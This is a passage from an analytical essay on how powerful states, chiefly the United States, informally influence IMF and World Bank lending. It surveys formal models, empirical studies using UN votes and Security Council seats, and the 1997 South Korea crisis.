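Verdier objects that Stone's argument fits only one distribution of power. It explains why other states let a superpower suspend the rules when its core interests are at stake, but not why states of similar strength cooperate informally. Any of these states could cheat on an agreement that isn't binding, but Verdier argues that a cheated state can limit its losses by switching to another partner. Outside options therefore support cooperation among equals in Verdier's account, whereas in Stone's they give one state an advantage over the rest.

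This narrows Stone's theory without refuting it. Stone says that in the EU a handful of major players share and negotiate informal influence. But the exchange of temporary control for formal power is clearest when one state's departure would hurt far more than any other's. If three or four members could each threaten to leave, the remaining members would have to tolerate overrides by all of them, and those three or four would also have to tolerate one another's.

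Another difficulty is that states do not have one fixed ranking of interests. Stone argues that the leading state intervenes when its stakes are high, which seems to assume that those stakes can be identified. But he reports that in 2001 the US State Department and the National Security Council pushed to extend the IMF's loans to Argentina, while the Treasury was initially reluctant. Whether an extension served or sacrificed American interests might therefore depend on which department judged it.

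The theory becomes circular, and impossible to disprove, if researchers infer high stakes from the fact that the United States intervened. They can avoid this by measuring a borrower's strategic importance and need for money beforehand, then checking whether the United States intervened where both were high. The theory can hold even when departments disagree, as long as the officials who want an exception win more often when the borrower is important and in trouble.

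Disagreement inside a government still limits what the theory can predict about a single case. Two equally important borrowers might get different treatment because different officials prevailed in Washington, or because a new administration took office. To the other members, this would look like the volatility that Stone says makes informal governance more likely, but the model doesn't explain what causes it.

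## Why do international officials favor a state that cannot outvote the rest?

In Stone's theory, the leading state gets its way by intervening, and each intervention has some downside for it. But it may often get favorable decisions without intervening. The officials who write loan proposals want them approved, so they have a reason to propose what the board's largest member will support.

IMF staff can hold a program back if they expect a hostile reaction from the board, and Chwieroth's *The Silent Revolution* (2012) considers this a significant power. The board almost never splits openly over the proposals it does receive. CEPR's *The IMF's Lost Influence in the 21st Century and Its Implications* cites an IMF executive director who counted 12 formal votes in the last 2,000 funding decisions. This record is weak evidence of who has influence, because proposals likely to fail may never reach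 the board.

Officials break no rule when they anticipate the leading state's wishes, so this is not an override. The leading state also loses very little by it, since other members see no intervention to object to.

### A model of officials who want approval

In April 2026, Malis and colleagues modeled how far this anticipation can go. Their model has a leading state, many other members and a secretariat that proposes projects. Each project has a public value, its contribution to economic development, and a political value to the leading state, which might be positive if the money goes to an ally and negative if it goes to a rival. Other members may also have private stakes, such as trade with the borrower.

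Everyone knows the political values. Nobody knows the development value for certain, but each player has some information about it. The secretariat's *expertise* is the accuracy of its own assessment. A decision then takes four steps:

1. The secretariat assesses a possible project and decides whether to recommend it.
2. If it recommends the project, it shares its assessment with all the members.
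3. The leading state and the other members each decide whether to support the project.
4. The organization funds the project if the supporters hold at least half of the votes. (This can be an informal tally, like the one behind the "sense of the meeting" at the IMF.)

The secretariat's officials in this model want their proposals approved and don't care about development or politics. Preparing a proposal takes work, and a rejection damages their reputation. Suppose they value an approval at 10, the work of preparing a proposal at −2 and a rejection at −6. They gain 8 if a proposal succeeds and lose 8 if it fails, so they recommend a project only if it has at least an even chance of approval.

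In the main version of the model, the leading state cares only about politics, so it supports a project if the political value exceeds its share of the cost. The other members support a project if they expect its development value, plus any private benefit, to exceed the cost to them.

### Two approval thresholds

Let α be the leading state's share of the votes, and suppose it is below one half. The other members hold the remaining 1 − α. If the leading state backs a project, the project needs another ½ − α of the total votes, so the fraction of the other members that must support it is

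(½ − α) / (1 − α) = (1 − 2α) / (2 − 2α).

If the leading state opposes the project, the entire half has to come from the other members, and the fraction is

½ / (1 − α) = 1 / (2 − 2α).

| Leading state's vote share | Support needed from the others if it backs the project | Support needed from the others if it opposes the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 16 percent (roughly the US share at the IMF and World Bank) | 40 percent | 60 percent |
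| 30 percent (the US share at the Inter-American Development Bank) | 29 percent | 71 percent |
| 45 percent | 9 percent | 91 percent |

If a state with 16 percent of the votes opposes a project instead of backing it, the share of the other states' votes needed to pass it rises from about 40 to about 60 percent. If the leading state's vote share is α, this gap is α / (1 − α), which grows faster than α. It is 19 percentage points when the leading state has 16 percent of the votes and 43 points when it has 30 percent.

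This gap matters to officials because they can't be sure how the other members will react. If the leading state backs a project, officials will recommend it on weaker evidence of its development value, because the project needs fewer other supporters. Malis and colleagues call this "shading" the recommendations. Officials do it even though they don't share the leading state's politics and nobody has asked them to.

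Shading lowers the average quality of the projects that the leading state backs. Suppose officials expect a project with a development score of 5 to win 45 percent of the other members' votes, and one with a score of 7 to win 65 percent. If the leading state has 16 percent of the votes and backs both projects, the officials recommend both, and the average score is 6. If it opposes both, they recommend only the better one, and the average is 7.

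The leading state in this example doesn't prefer bad projects, and its support doesn't make any project worse. So if researchers find that politically favored projects perform badly, they can't conclude that political influence damaged them, because those projects may have been approved under a lower standard.

### How expertise weakens the leading state

As the secretariat's assessments improve, members rely more on them and less on their own information, so their opinions converge. Suppose the secretariat knows a project's exact value and the members have no private stakes. The members will all support the project if it is worth its cost and all oppose it otherwise. A threshold of 40 percent then gives the same result as one of 60 percent, and the officials can ignore the leading state. Extra votes therefore help the leading state less when the secretariat is more expert.

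The leading state can still gain when the secretariat becomes somewhat more expert. A poorly informed secretariat proposes little because it fears rejection. With better information, it will propose more projects, including some that the leading state wants. But officials also grow more indifferent to the leading state's politics as their expertise grows, and eventually the state loses more from this than it gains from the extra proposals.

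The leading state may even want to leave if the secretariat is too well informed. Suppose half of the worthwhile projects are in friendly countries and worth 5 each to the leading state, while the other half are in hostile countries and worth −5 each. If a perfectly informed secretariat recommends projects purely on merit, their average political value to the leading state is zero, and it still has to pay its share of the cost. Malis and colleagues conclude that a secretariat needs enough expertise to attract the other members, but not so much that the leading state leaves.

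This conclusion depends on what the leading state wants. In an extension of the model where the state also values development, Malis and colleagues prove that it will reject a perfectly expert organization only if it gives development a low enough weight. A government that cared a lot about development might welcome better staff.

Malis and colleagues also suggest that the World Bank's growing expertise helps explain American dissatisfaction with it. The timing fits, but over the same decades other members became richer and the Cold War ended, which could also explain the dissatisfaction. Malis and colleagues illustrate their history with values they chose and don't estimate the effect of expertise from data, so this part of the argument is still speculative.

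### Why other members might give up votes

In the model, the other members can do better by giving some of their votes to the leading state, especially when the secretariat has little expertise. Officials who can't predict how the members will react hold back some projects that the members would have liked. But they know the leading state's position in advance, so they are more willing to propose the projects it backs when it has more votes.

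If the leading state's share of the votes approaches one half, however, its support alone decides what passes, and development value stops mattering. The other members would then rather stay out, so they prefer the leading state to have an intermediate share. For conditions like those after the Second World War, when most members were poor and development economics was new, Malis and colleagues suggest a bargain in which the leading state has a third of the votes and pays 90 percent of the cost.

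Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator at the IMF's founding, also warned that making votes strictly proportional to financial contributions would let one or two powers control the Fund, and he doubted that many countries would then join. Malis and colleagues see this as an example of Ikenberry's strategic restraint. In their model, though, a state that accepts fewer votes still has influence through the officials.

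### What the model leaves out

The model covers one project at a time, so members can't trade a vote on one loan for a favor on another. It also gives the leading state no veto over individual projects. If that state had one, officials would fully adapt their proposals to its wishes, and the other members would have little reason to stay. Leaving out the veto is realistic for ordinary loans, and the United States has lost many votes in development banks.

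Another assumption is that staff hide nothing once they recommend a project. Malis and colleagues defend this for the World Bank, which publishes long appraisals and has an independent group that evaluates completed projects. It is harder to defend for the IMF, whose staff, according to Stone, kept American officials better informed than other directors. Chwieroth adds that many directors lack the staff to check a proposal or develop an alternative.

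Privileged access may also help officials anticipate what the leading state wants. In the model everyone already knows this, but real officials have to find out. If they talk regularly to American officials, they can learn what Washington would accept before they write a proposal, while other governments don't see the proposal until it is finished.

In the formal model in Stone's 2011 book, the leading state can veto a decision after the organization makes it, and the secretariat makes no strategic choices. Malis and colleagues think this model fits everyday lending less well than constitutional questions, which need 85 percent of the IMF's votes. Stone expects the leading state to intervene occasionally, when its stakes are high, whereas in the model of Malis and colleagues, officials favor that state even on routine projects, and more so when it has more votes. Both mechanisms could operate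 in the same organization.

### Do World Bank staff anticipate American wishes?

The closest evidence comes from *Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020), which examines the conditions on about 600 World Bank loans between 2005 and 2018. These loans support a government's general budget, and the borrower must make certain policy changes before the board approves the money. Clark and Dolan compared each country with itself over time. When a country's votes on important questions in the UN General Assembly moved away from those of the United States, its next loans tended to have more conditions.

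The effect is moderate. Going from the closest to the most distant voting record in the data raised the number of conditions by about 30 percent and the number of policy areas they covered by about 60 percent. The result for policy areas is more robust. When Clark and Dolan dropped every loan with missing data, which removed over 40 percent of the sample, the result for the number of conditions was no longer statistically significant.

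Clark and Dolan found no evidence that temporary members of the UN Security Council received easier loan terms. If governments were trading favors, these members should have received them, because they had valuable votes to offer. The officials Clark and Dolan interviewed also recalled no requests to weaken a loan's conditions, but they found it plausible that staff would speed up a loan for a preferred borrower, which means requiring fewer reforms.

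Clark and Dolan think staff may please the United States both deliberately and without noticing. One reason to do so deliberately is that the Bank's fund for poor countries depends on donors' pledges, which come up for renewal every three years. US law also requires the American director to oppose certain loans. This opposition can't block a loan by itself, but Clark and Dolan quote the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas as finding that it affected which loans management brought to the board. This closely matches the behavior in the model.

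Staff may also favor American allies unknowingly, because they see the world much as the US does. US citizens made up about a quarter of the Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015, and Indians, the next largest group, made up 6 percent. The officials interviewed were surprised by the main finding and struggled to explain it. Clark and Dolan take this as a sign that the influence is indirect or unconscious. But we would expect the same reaction if the finding were a statistical accident, so it isn't strong evidence for either explanation.

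Staff also have reasons to care about quality. According to Malik and Stone, the Bank's project evaluations affect the personnel evaluations of the people who manage those projects. Clark and Dolan cite Malik and Stone's study as one that did not find geopolitical influence on the Bank.

None of this tests the model's main predictions about vote shares and expertise. Clark and Dolan studied the terms of approved loans, but the model is about which projects officials propose, and proposals that nobody wrote are much harder to study.

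### Officials with aims of their own

Chwieroth argues that IMF staff have informal influence that doesn't come from powerful states. Many staff believe that promotion depends on negotiating large and successful programs. They have learned that a program is more likely to succeed if the borrower's officials agree with its aims, so they look for officials who think as they do. Chwieroth examined 143 loans to 29 developing countries between 1975 and 1998. Loans were larger, relative to a country's quota, when its senior economic officials had professional training similar to that of the IMF staff.

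In the early 1980s, Chile's finance minister, Luis Escobar Cerda, raised tariffs and increased spending, and the IMF suspended formal talks. IMF staff then went as far as holding informal discussions with Hernán Büchi, a banking regulator who shared many of the Fund's goals. Büchi became finance minister in 1985, and those discussions formed the basis of a $750 million program.

Washington may well have liked such loans, but Chwieroth objects to attributing them to US influence unless Washington pressed for them. On this view, staff who advance a powerful state's interests on their own initiative are acting autonomously. But a state might not need to press, because the organization already hires people who agree with it. Chwieroth accepts that powerful members have set up controls to keep staff behavior close to the members' long-term preferences. So the disagreement is partly about what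 should count as influence.

Cases where staff and the leading state disagree are more informative. In the mid-1980s the IMF was reluctant to support Argentina's wage and price controls. It lent under American pressure, but refused to increase the amount. In 1988 Argentina asked the IMF to support a similar program, and it refused to lend at all, despite a direct appeal from the US Treasury Secretary. Officials who only wanted to please the United States would have approved the loan.

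Individual officials also differ. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, followed 835 IMF mission chiefs, who lead the Fund's work on a country, as they moved between countries. Some consistently set more conditions than others in similar circumstances. A chief one standard deviation stricter than average added about 2.2 conditions to a program, or 6 percent. But where the borrower was a close US ally, the chief's personal leanings had no statistically significant effect on conditions. This fits the idea that officials have less freedom when the leading state cares about the outcome, though it doesn't show whether they anticipated its wishes or were told them directly.

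### Keeping experts from using what they know

A leading state that dislikes an expert secretariat may be able to restrict how the staff use their knowledge instead of leaving. Malis and colleagues cite Honig (2018), *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, as evidence that political pressure can do this. Honig collected success ratings for more than 9,000 projects by nine national and international aid agencies. Agencies with less secure political support tended to control their field staff more tightly, partly because they had to keep proving results to politicians.

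This control did the most harm in unpredictable countries, where staff needed to use their own judgment. Honig estimated that the most constrained agency's success ratings, on a six-point scale, would be over half a point lower in a country about as fragile as Nigeria than in one about as stable as Armenia. For the least constrained agency, the difference would be about 0.06 points. The ratings came from the agencies themselves or their evaluators, but Honig compared each agency only with its own record elsewhere, so an agency whose ratings were generous everywhere would not distort the result.

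In South Africa, Honig compared American and British projects to improve local government. The American agency counted training sessions and attendees, and kept going even though some of its team thought the training was failing. The British agency placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set their own goals. They achieved some changes, although the project was not a great success.

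Honig's findings show that an organization can have expertise and still be unable to use it. They are weaker evidence that leading states suppress expertise to protect their influence, because the detailed cases involve national agencies, and the politicians in those cases mostly wanted proof that the money was producing results, not favors for allies.

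## How is unwritten influence measured, and what do the measurements show?

The boards of the IMF and the World Bank rarely vote, and a government that gets its way before a meeting may leave no record of what it wanted. Researchers therefore look for influence in its results. They compare borrowers that matter to the United States with similar borrowers that matter less, and check whether the first group gets more money or easier terms.

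Such a difference can have several causes. Suppose the IMF makes a generous loan to an American ally. The United States may have pressed for the loan, or the staff may have guessed that it wanted one. But Japan and the large European shareholders may have wanted the loan just as much. Or the ally may follow economic policies that the Fund favors, in which case the loan reflects agreement rather than influence.

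### Voting with the United States

The most common measure of a country's closeness to the United States is its voting record in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, name Strom Thacker (1999) among the first to apply it to the IMF. The measure covers nearly every country in every year, and because Assembly resolutions are not binding, governments lose little by voting as they really think.

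Early studies counted how often two countries voted the same way. This count can change even when nobody's views do. Suppose a country always sides with the United States on trade and never on the Middle East. If Middle East resolutions grow from a third of the agenda to two thirds, and the rest are about trade, its agreement with the United States falls from 67 to 33 percent. Newer studies estimate each country's "ideal point", a position on a scale that allows for changes in the agenda, and measure its distance from the American one.

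Copelovitch and Powers used this distance to study IMF lending between 1974 and 2014. They compared each of 159 countries with itself over time, controlling for population, GDP, type of government and past borrowing. When a country moved one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference in the data) away from the United States, its chance of starting a new program in a given year fell by about 3.5 percentage points. Its programs also had about 10 more conditions, on a weighted count. The size of its programs didn't change. Only the result for conditions is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

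The link is much weaker without the controls. Between 1981 and 2017, distance from the United States had a correlation of −0.07 with loan size and −0.03 with the number of conditions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

A country's closeness to the United States also differs from its importance to Washington. A small country may always vote with the United States and matter little to it, while Washington may badly need help from a government that usually votes the other way. Copelovitch and Powers give Egypt and Pakistan as examples of strategically important borrowers whose loans the voting measure does not predict well.

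Votes can also be a result of influence. Copelovitch and Powers cite a 2013 study by Carter and Stone, which found that some states vote with the United States because it can credibly threaten to cut their aid. A new government with market-friendly views might also begin to vote more often with the United States at the UN and adopt more of the policies the IMF prefers in the same year. Comparing a country with itself over time controls for its permanent features, but not for such a change.

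### A temporary seat on the Security Council

A better test would look at countries that suddenly become more important to powerful states for reasons unrelated to their economies. The UN Security Council comes close to allowing such a test. It has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so for two years a country such as Cape Verde has a vote on sanctions and war. Because it can't stand for immediate re-election, its added importance ends on a date fixed in advance.

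Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used these terms to study American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country receives $20 million a year before its election and $36 million a year on the Council, while aid to other countries rises by 20 percent. Without the seat, the country would probably have received about $24 million, so the estimated effect of the seat is a 50 percent increase, from $24 million to $36 million.

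Comparing the country with itself over time removes the effect of its permanent traits, such as location or colonial history. Subtracting the change in other countries then removes anything that affected them all, such as a larger American aid budget. The remaining difference reflects whatever changed for this country when it joined the Council.

Something other than the country's vote might explain the extra aid. A new government might have decided to play a larger part in the world, and won both a Council seat and donors' sympathy. Or the seat might have given the country a platform to publicize its needs. Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations in two ways.

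The first test was whether aid fell after the term ended. The new government would still be in office and donors would still know about the country's needs, so if either explained the increase, aid should stay near $36 million. If donors were paying for a vote, aid should fall back toward $24 million.

They also compared quiet years with eventful ones. A vote is worth more when the Council is debating a war, but countries usually start campaigning for a seat years before they take it. When Cameroon and Angola started campaigning, they could not have known that they would be members when the United States sought support for invading Iraq. An ambitious new government might explain why a country has a seat, but not why the seat brings in more money in eventful years.

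On average, American aid to a country rose by 59 percent, or about $16 million a year, when it served on the UN Security Council, though the data are compatible with an increase anywhere from almost zero to about 150 percent. Kuziemko and Werker then sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members got essentially no extra aid in the third of years with the least coverage, and nearly 170 percent more in the third with the most.

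The timing also fits. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then mostly fell back.

The 170 percent figure is less reliable than the pattern. Kuziemko and Werker measured proportional changes and counted countries without American aid as receiving one dollar, so a country that went from nothing to $1 million counted as a million-fold increase. When they left out the cases without aid, the increase in the most newsworthy years was about 40 percent, which was still statistically significant.

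Kuziemko and Werker also examined development aid from UN agencies. The average increase of 8 percent is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but in the most newsworthy years aid rose by 53 percent. The clearest increase came from UNICEF, the children's agency, which has had an American director since 1947. They take this as a sign of American influence inside the UN. The evidence is suggestive, but of their 15 estimates, covering five agencies in three kinds of year, only one was significant at the 5 percent level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

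### What would spoil the comparison

The Council design fails if something else that affects aid changes at the same time as membership. For example, a war might make neighboring countries more likely to win a seat, increase their need for aid and put the Council in the news. Kuziemko and Werker partly addressed this by controlling for wars in the recipient country and by checking that their results held without 1990 and 1991, the years of the Gulf crisis.

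It also fails if aid helps a country win the seat. Elections take place about three months before the term begins, so some of the extra aid in the election year may have come before the vote. The United States might have been helping friendly governments win seats. This wouldn't explain why aid peaked in the second year of the term, but it could explain part of the early increase.

The seats are not assigned at random either. Regional groups nominate candidates, a candidate needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly, and large countries serve more often. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win. This matters less when comparing poor countries, which receive more aid than they give. Still, a researcher has to assume that the *timing* of a poor country's term is unrelated to its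 finances.

### From American aid to IMF loans

The United States can give aid without going through an international organization, so these findings don't show influence inside one. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2008) extended the design to the IMF. Tanzania got its first IMF program in 1975, the year it first joined the Council. An IMF spokesman attributed the loans largely to the oil crisis that followed the Arab embargo. A single case can't show whether the Council seat mattered, so Dreher and colleagues collected data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004.

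Countries on the Council were in an IMF program 34 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other countries. When Dreher and colleagues compared each country's years on the Council with its other years, the gap was about 4 percentage points. The gap appeared only among low- and middle-income countries, as expected, since rich countries had stopped borrowing from the Fund. The result held with many combinations of economic and political controls.

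The ten elected members' votes rarely decide anything, so by one standard measure they together have less than 2 percent of the voting power on the Council. Dreher and colleagues suggest that powerful states still pay for these votes because large majorities make an action look legitimate. They cite a study in which the Council's support for a use of force raised the US president's approval rating by as much as 9 points.

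IMF loans are also a convenient way to pay another government for a favor. The United States covers only a fraction of each loan, the Fund can withhold later installments if the borrower misbehaves, and neither government has to admit to a trade.

The evidence for vote buying is weaker for IMF lending than for American aid. Dreher and colleagues compared quiet and eventful years, as Kuziemko and Werker had, and found no significant difference. That comparison was the best protection against other explanations. The IMF result relies more on the finding that countries were no more likely than usual to be in a program in the years just before or after their terms. Membership had no effect on loan size.

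The extra IMF loans to members of the UN Security Council could come from an agreement among all of the Fund's major shareholders, rather than from US influence alone. Dreher and colleagues argue that these shareholders all care about Council votes, so a seat makes a country more important to Japan and France as well as to the United States.

*Global Horse Trading* recorded only who had a seat. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a working paper by Axel Dreher, Valentin Lang and colleagues, also recorded how members voted between 1960 and 2015. American allies received more bilateral aid. Countries less friendly to the United States received IMF loans if they voted with it, and members that voted against it received nothing extra. Dreher, Lang and colleagues suggest that American voters accept open aid to friendly governments, while administrations prefer to hide payments to governments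 those voters dislike.

If this is right, studies that use General Assembly votes could miss even strong influence. The United States would be using the IMF mainly to reward countries that are *not* close to it, so researchers who looked for better treatment of close allies could find nothing.

### Counting conditions

Easier terms may be a better sign of influence than the existence of a loan, because many countries borrow for purely economic reasons. Dreher and colleagues examined 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. In these letters, governments set out the policies they promise in return for IMF money. Letters from Council members had 17 conditions on average, compared with 21 for the others. After controlling for other factors, the difference was about three conditions.

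Few of the 38 countries served on the Council in those years, so Dreher and colleagues call the finding preliminary. Copelovitch and Powers found some support in a larger sample, although they included Council membership only as a control. In most of their estimates, countries that had served on the Council the year before had about 9 fewer weighted conditions. However, these countries were no more likely to start a new program.

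A less obvious weakness of counting conditions is that only borrowers have them. Suppose 28 of every 100 countries would borrow whether or not they were on the Council, with 21 conditions each. Membership leads another 6 to borrow, and their problems are mild enough that the ordinary rules would require only 10 conditions each. The 34 borrowers would then average about 19 conditions, so nearly half of the difference between 21 and 17 would appear even if the Fund had not relaxed any conditions.

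The number of conditions may also be a poor measure of how demanding they are. A promise to publish a budget report counts the same as a promise to close state banks unless researchers weight the conditions, and then the result depends on the weights they choose.

Stone used MONA, the IMF's database for monitoring its loan programs, for the statistical tests in his 2008 article and 2011 book. Malis and colleagues cite both among the studies in which politically important countries got fewer and less stringent loan conditions. Stone expects special treatment only where strategic importance and need coincide, so a test has to examine the two together. MONA is better suited to that test than to one based on Council membership. When Dreher and colleagues tried to repeat their Council analysis with MONA, they found only two countries that had served on the Council while under a program.

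### Enforcement and speed

A government can also accept strict conditions and then ignore them. The IMF may then withhold the next installment, or grant a waiver and pay anyway. In a study of lending in Africa, Stone (2004) argued that the Fund's major shareholders intervene to stop it from enforcing conditions consistently. Borrowers learn that their access to money depends on having a powerful patron.

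Roland Vaubel had proposed instead that enforcement is weak because the Fund wants to keep lending to justify its budget. In that case the Fund would have reason to be lenient with every borrower, whereas pressure from shareholders should help mainly the countries with connections. Still, a waiver is hard to interpret by itself, since a country may have missed its budget target because of a drought, and any sensible lender would make allowances for that.

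Another measure is how quickly the World Bank pays out money to borrowing countries. Malis and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kersting and Kilby, among others, as showing that countries aligned with the United States are paid faster. Kersting and Kilby also found that payments sped up before an election in the borrowing country if its government was aligned with the United States, and slowed down if it was not.

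The comparison is clever because the board has already approved these loans, so the projects' merits are less likely to explain the difference. An election also gives outside powers a reason to care about timing. The main weakness is that borrowers also affect how fast the money is paid out. The Bank usually pays as work gets done, and governments often hurry to finish roads and schools before an election. But this would explain the result only if aligned governments hurried more than others.

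### What directors say

All of these measures infer influence from what a borrower received. The text of board discussions offers more direct evidence of what governments wanted. Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025) used statements from 3,111 IMF discussions between 1995 and 2015. With records like these, researchers can find cases where the American director disagreed with the others and check whose view the final decision followed. This is the best way to distinguish influence from agreement, because researchers don't have to guess governments' preferences from UN votes on unrelated subjects.

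But a director who has settled a matter with the staff beforehand doesn't need to argue for it at the meeting, and directors who expect to lose may also keep quiet. The statements are therefore likely to miss the kinds of influence described by Stone and by Malis and colleagues, and a board that seems to agree on everything may or may not have one very powerful member.

### Is it American influence?

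Copelovitch and Powers argue that research on the IMF has exaggerated US influence inside the Fund by using UN General Assembly votes to measure how close countries are to the United States. They propose two other measures, based on the treaties a country has joined and its memberships in international organizations. In their view, these lasting commitments are better evidence of shared interests than votes on non-binding resolutions.

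If the United States helps its friends, countries further from it should be less likely to get a program, should get smaller ones and should face more conditions. The results for a move of one standard deviation away from the United States were mixed:

| Measure of distance | Chance of a new program | Size of program | Weighted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly votes | About 3.5 points lower (weak evidence) | No clear change | About 10 more |
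| Treaties joined | About 6 points higher | About 60 percent larger | About 10 more |
| Memberships in organizations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Memberships in organizations with powers to settle disputes or enforce rules | No clear change | No clear change | About 26 more |

The treaty results for new programs and their size are the opposite of what the conventional view predicts, but the results for conditions mostly support it.

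Copelovitch and Powers then replaced distance from the United States with average distance from the Fund's five historically largest shareholders: the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The average often predicted lending about as well as distance from the United States alone. The five tend to be close to the same borrowers, and from 1983 to 2003 the correlations between their voting affinities with borrowers ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. A study that finds that the Fund treats friends of the United States better would therefore usually find the same for friends of Japan or Germany.

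Cases where the five disagree are more useful. In 1989 the United States strongly supported Mexico's request for an immediate 40 percent increase in an IMF loan, but Britain and Germany opposed it and the increase was postponed. Copelovitch and Powers also tested whether the effect of a borrower's closeness to the United States depended on how far the United States stood from the other four. In most versions of the test, it didn't. In one, the United States seemed able to shrink programs for countries it was distant from, but they found no sign that it could enlarge programs for countries close to it.

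They also point out that much American influence comes before the IMF acts. If the Federal Reserve has already lent a country dollars, the country may not need the Fund at all, and friends of the United States will then seem to get fewer IMF loans. If the country does go to the Fund, its problem is smaller, and it may get milder conditions for that reason alone. So American help outside the Fund can hide favoritism in counts of IMF loans and look like favoritism in comparisons of their conditions.

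The criticism of General Assembly votes is convincing, but the alternative measures have their own problems. Copelovitch and Powers themselves note that treaty membership mostly reflects economic ties, especially trade. A country can have a very different set of treaties from the United States and still host an important American base. Both measures also change slowly, while Stone's theory is about sudden needs.

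They compare each country with itself over time but don't adjust separately for each year. If countries' treaty commitments and IMF lending both changed over the decades for unrelated reasons, that could explain part of the surprising treaty result. They also tested whether friends of the United States do better on average, not whether important countries do better in an emergency. A weak average effect is therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that the IMF is simply an American instrument than against Stone's argument.

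Few researchers have debated the challenge directly, but some newer studies also avoid relying only on UN votes. *How Does the US Affect the Lending Decision Preferences of the International Monetary Fund?* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) found that countries with closer economic ties to the United States were more likely to get IMF loans and tended to get larger ones. Countries that cooperated militarily with the United States also had better access. This conflicts with the treaty results, even though treaties are supposed to reflect economic ties.

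Chen and Zhang trace the influence to the appointment of senior officials. Borrowers could partly offset it by having their own citizens in senior positions at the IMF. This fits the idea that control over staff matters more than votes, although countries with many senior IMF officials may also differ in other ways.

Oriola and Saadaoui (2026) used monthly data from more than 100 countries to see how the currencies of elected Council members reacted to new IMF loans. If traders expect the United States to stand behind allied borrowers, loans to those countries should reassure them more than loans to others. Oriola and Saadaoui found some evidence of this, but it was only marginally robust.

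### Putting the estimates together

Evidence that politics affects the terms of loans is stronger than evidence that it affects their size. Friendly or temporarily important countries get fewer IMF conditions when researchers measure friendliness or importance by General Assembly votes, treaties, Security Council seats or one of the two membership measures. These measures have different weaknesses, so a single error is unlikely to explain all the results. The World Bank evidence is less consistent, since Clark and Dolan found easier terms for countries that voted with the United States but not for Security Council members.

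Findings on access to IMF loans depend on the measure. In one study, Council members were more often in IMF programs, but in another they were no more likely to start one. Loan size increased with the economic ties Chen and Zhang measured, but not with General Assembly votes. Council members did not receive larger loans in the original Council study.

It is harder to say whose influence this is. In the estimates for conditions based on treaties and on organizations with enforcement powers, distance from the five largest shareholders had almost the same effect as distance from the United States. The research supports the claim that powerful shareholders get better terms for countries they care about, but not that the United States could do so against the wishes of the other four.

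Averages also don't show how the influence works. A loan might have fewer conditions because a Treasury official called, because staff anticipated a complaint, or because the large shareholders reached an agreement. Only the first would clearly be an override. If overrides are as rare as Stone expects, they may also barely change the average in a large sample. If the United States intervened in one loan out of 20 and had 10 conditions removed, the average would fall by only half a condition, which would be hard to detect when programs typically have about 20 conditions. To find out who asked for what, researchers need the records of individual negotiations.

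## How did the United States steer the IMF in particular crises?

Some of the best records of individual negotiations come from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, whose staff can read internal documents and interview the people involved. Its 2003 report, *The IMF and Recent Capital Account Crises*, reconstructs the Fund's dealings with South Korea, Indonesia and Brazil. It finds that large shareholders intervened in the Korean and Indonesian programs, though not always in the way critics alleged.

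### South Korea, 1997

In November 1997, foreign banks were refusing to renew short-term loans to South Korean banks, and South Korea was running out of dollars. The United States had troops there and had good reason to fear that the panic would spread.

IMF staff prepared for the negotiations believing that Korea had $30 billion in reserves. According to the IMF annex on Korea, the usable amount was about $11 billion and falling fast. Staff expected foreign banks to renew only 20 percent of their short-term loans, so they relied on money that rich governments had offered as a "second line of defense". At almost the last minute, headquarters told the negotiators that they could no longer count on it. The Fund then asked the major shareholder governments to consider joint action to get private banks to renew their loans, but the governments were reluctant to interfere.

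The staff closed the gap by assuming instead that banks would renew 80 percent of the loans. If $40 billion of loans were falling due, for example, Korea would have to find $32 billion at a renewal rate of 20 percent, but only $8 billion at 80 percent. The evaluators called the change arbitrary.

The Executive Board approved the program on December 4. The staff report gave directors two estimates of the money Korea needed, $55 billion in the text and $33 billion in a table, and did not explain the difference. None of the program documents included the assumed renewal rates, and the evaluators learned of them only from interviews. A director without other sources of information would have had trouble seeing how much the program depended on those rates.

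The IMF announced a $55 billion package, including more than $20 billion from governments that had promised only to consider lending it. Senior US Treasury officials had fully expected the agreement to restore creditors' confidence, according to Euromoney's *Background to the negotiations*. Instead the won fell sharply, and by mid-December the staff projected that usable reserves would drop to $4.5 billion by the end of the year, enough for less than two weeks of imports.

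After Korea's presidential election on December 18, Korean, American and IMF officials discussed pressing the banks to jointly renew their loans. The IMF's large shareholders dropped their objections. Finance ministries and central banks contacted the big banks in their countries, and on December 24 they announced that the banks would keep their credit lines open. The IMF helped monitor the renewals daily. Korea's economy shrank by 6.7 percent in 1998 but recovered strongly the next year.

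Critics in Korea suspected that the United States had also used the loan to open the country to American banks. The US government insisted on strong reforms, and a Treasury official stayed close to the negotiations. But IMF staff had recommended more access for foreign banks two months earlier, and they included the recommendation in their briefing paper before the talks began. Former senior US officials told the evaluators that their only direct contribution was a penalty interest rate on the dollars that Korea's central bank lent to Korean banks.

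Those officials had an obvious reason to play down their role, and Stone concluded in a study of IMF crises that the United States played a dominant part in setting the structural conditions. The two accounts may be compatible, because American pressure could have turned reforms the staff already favored into loan conditions.

Later that December the IMF created the Supplemental Reserve Facility. Under that decision, the IMF could lend to countries with a large short-term need for money after "a sudden and disruptive loss of market confidence". This gave emergency loans like Korea's a basis in the written rules.

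### Indonesia, 1997–98

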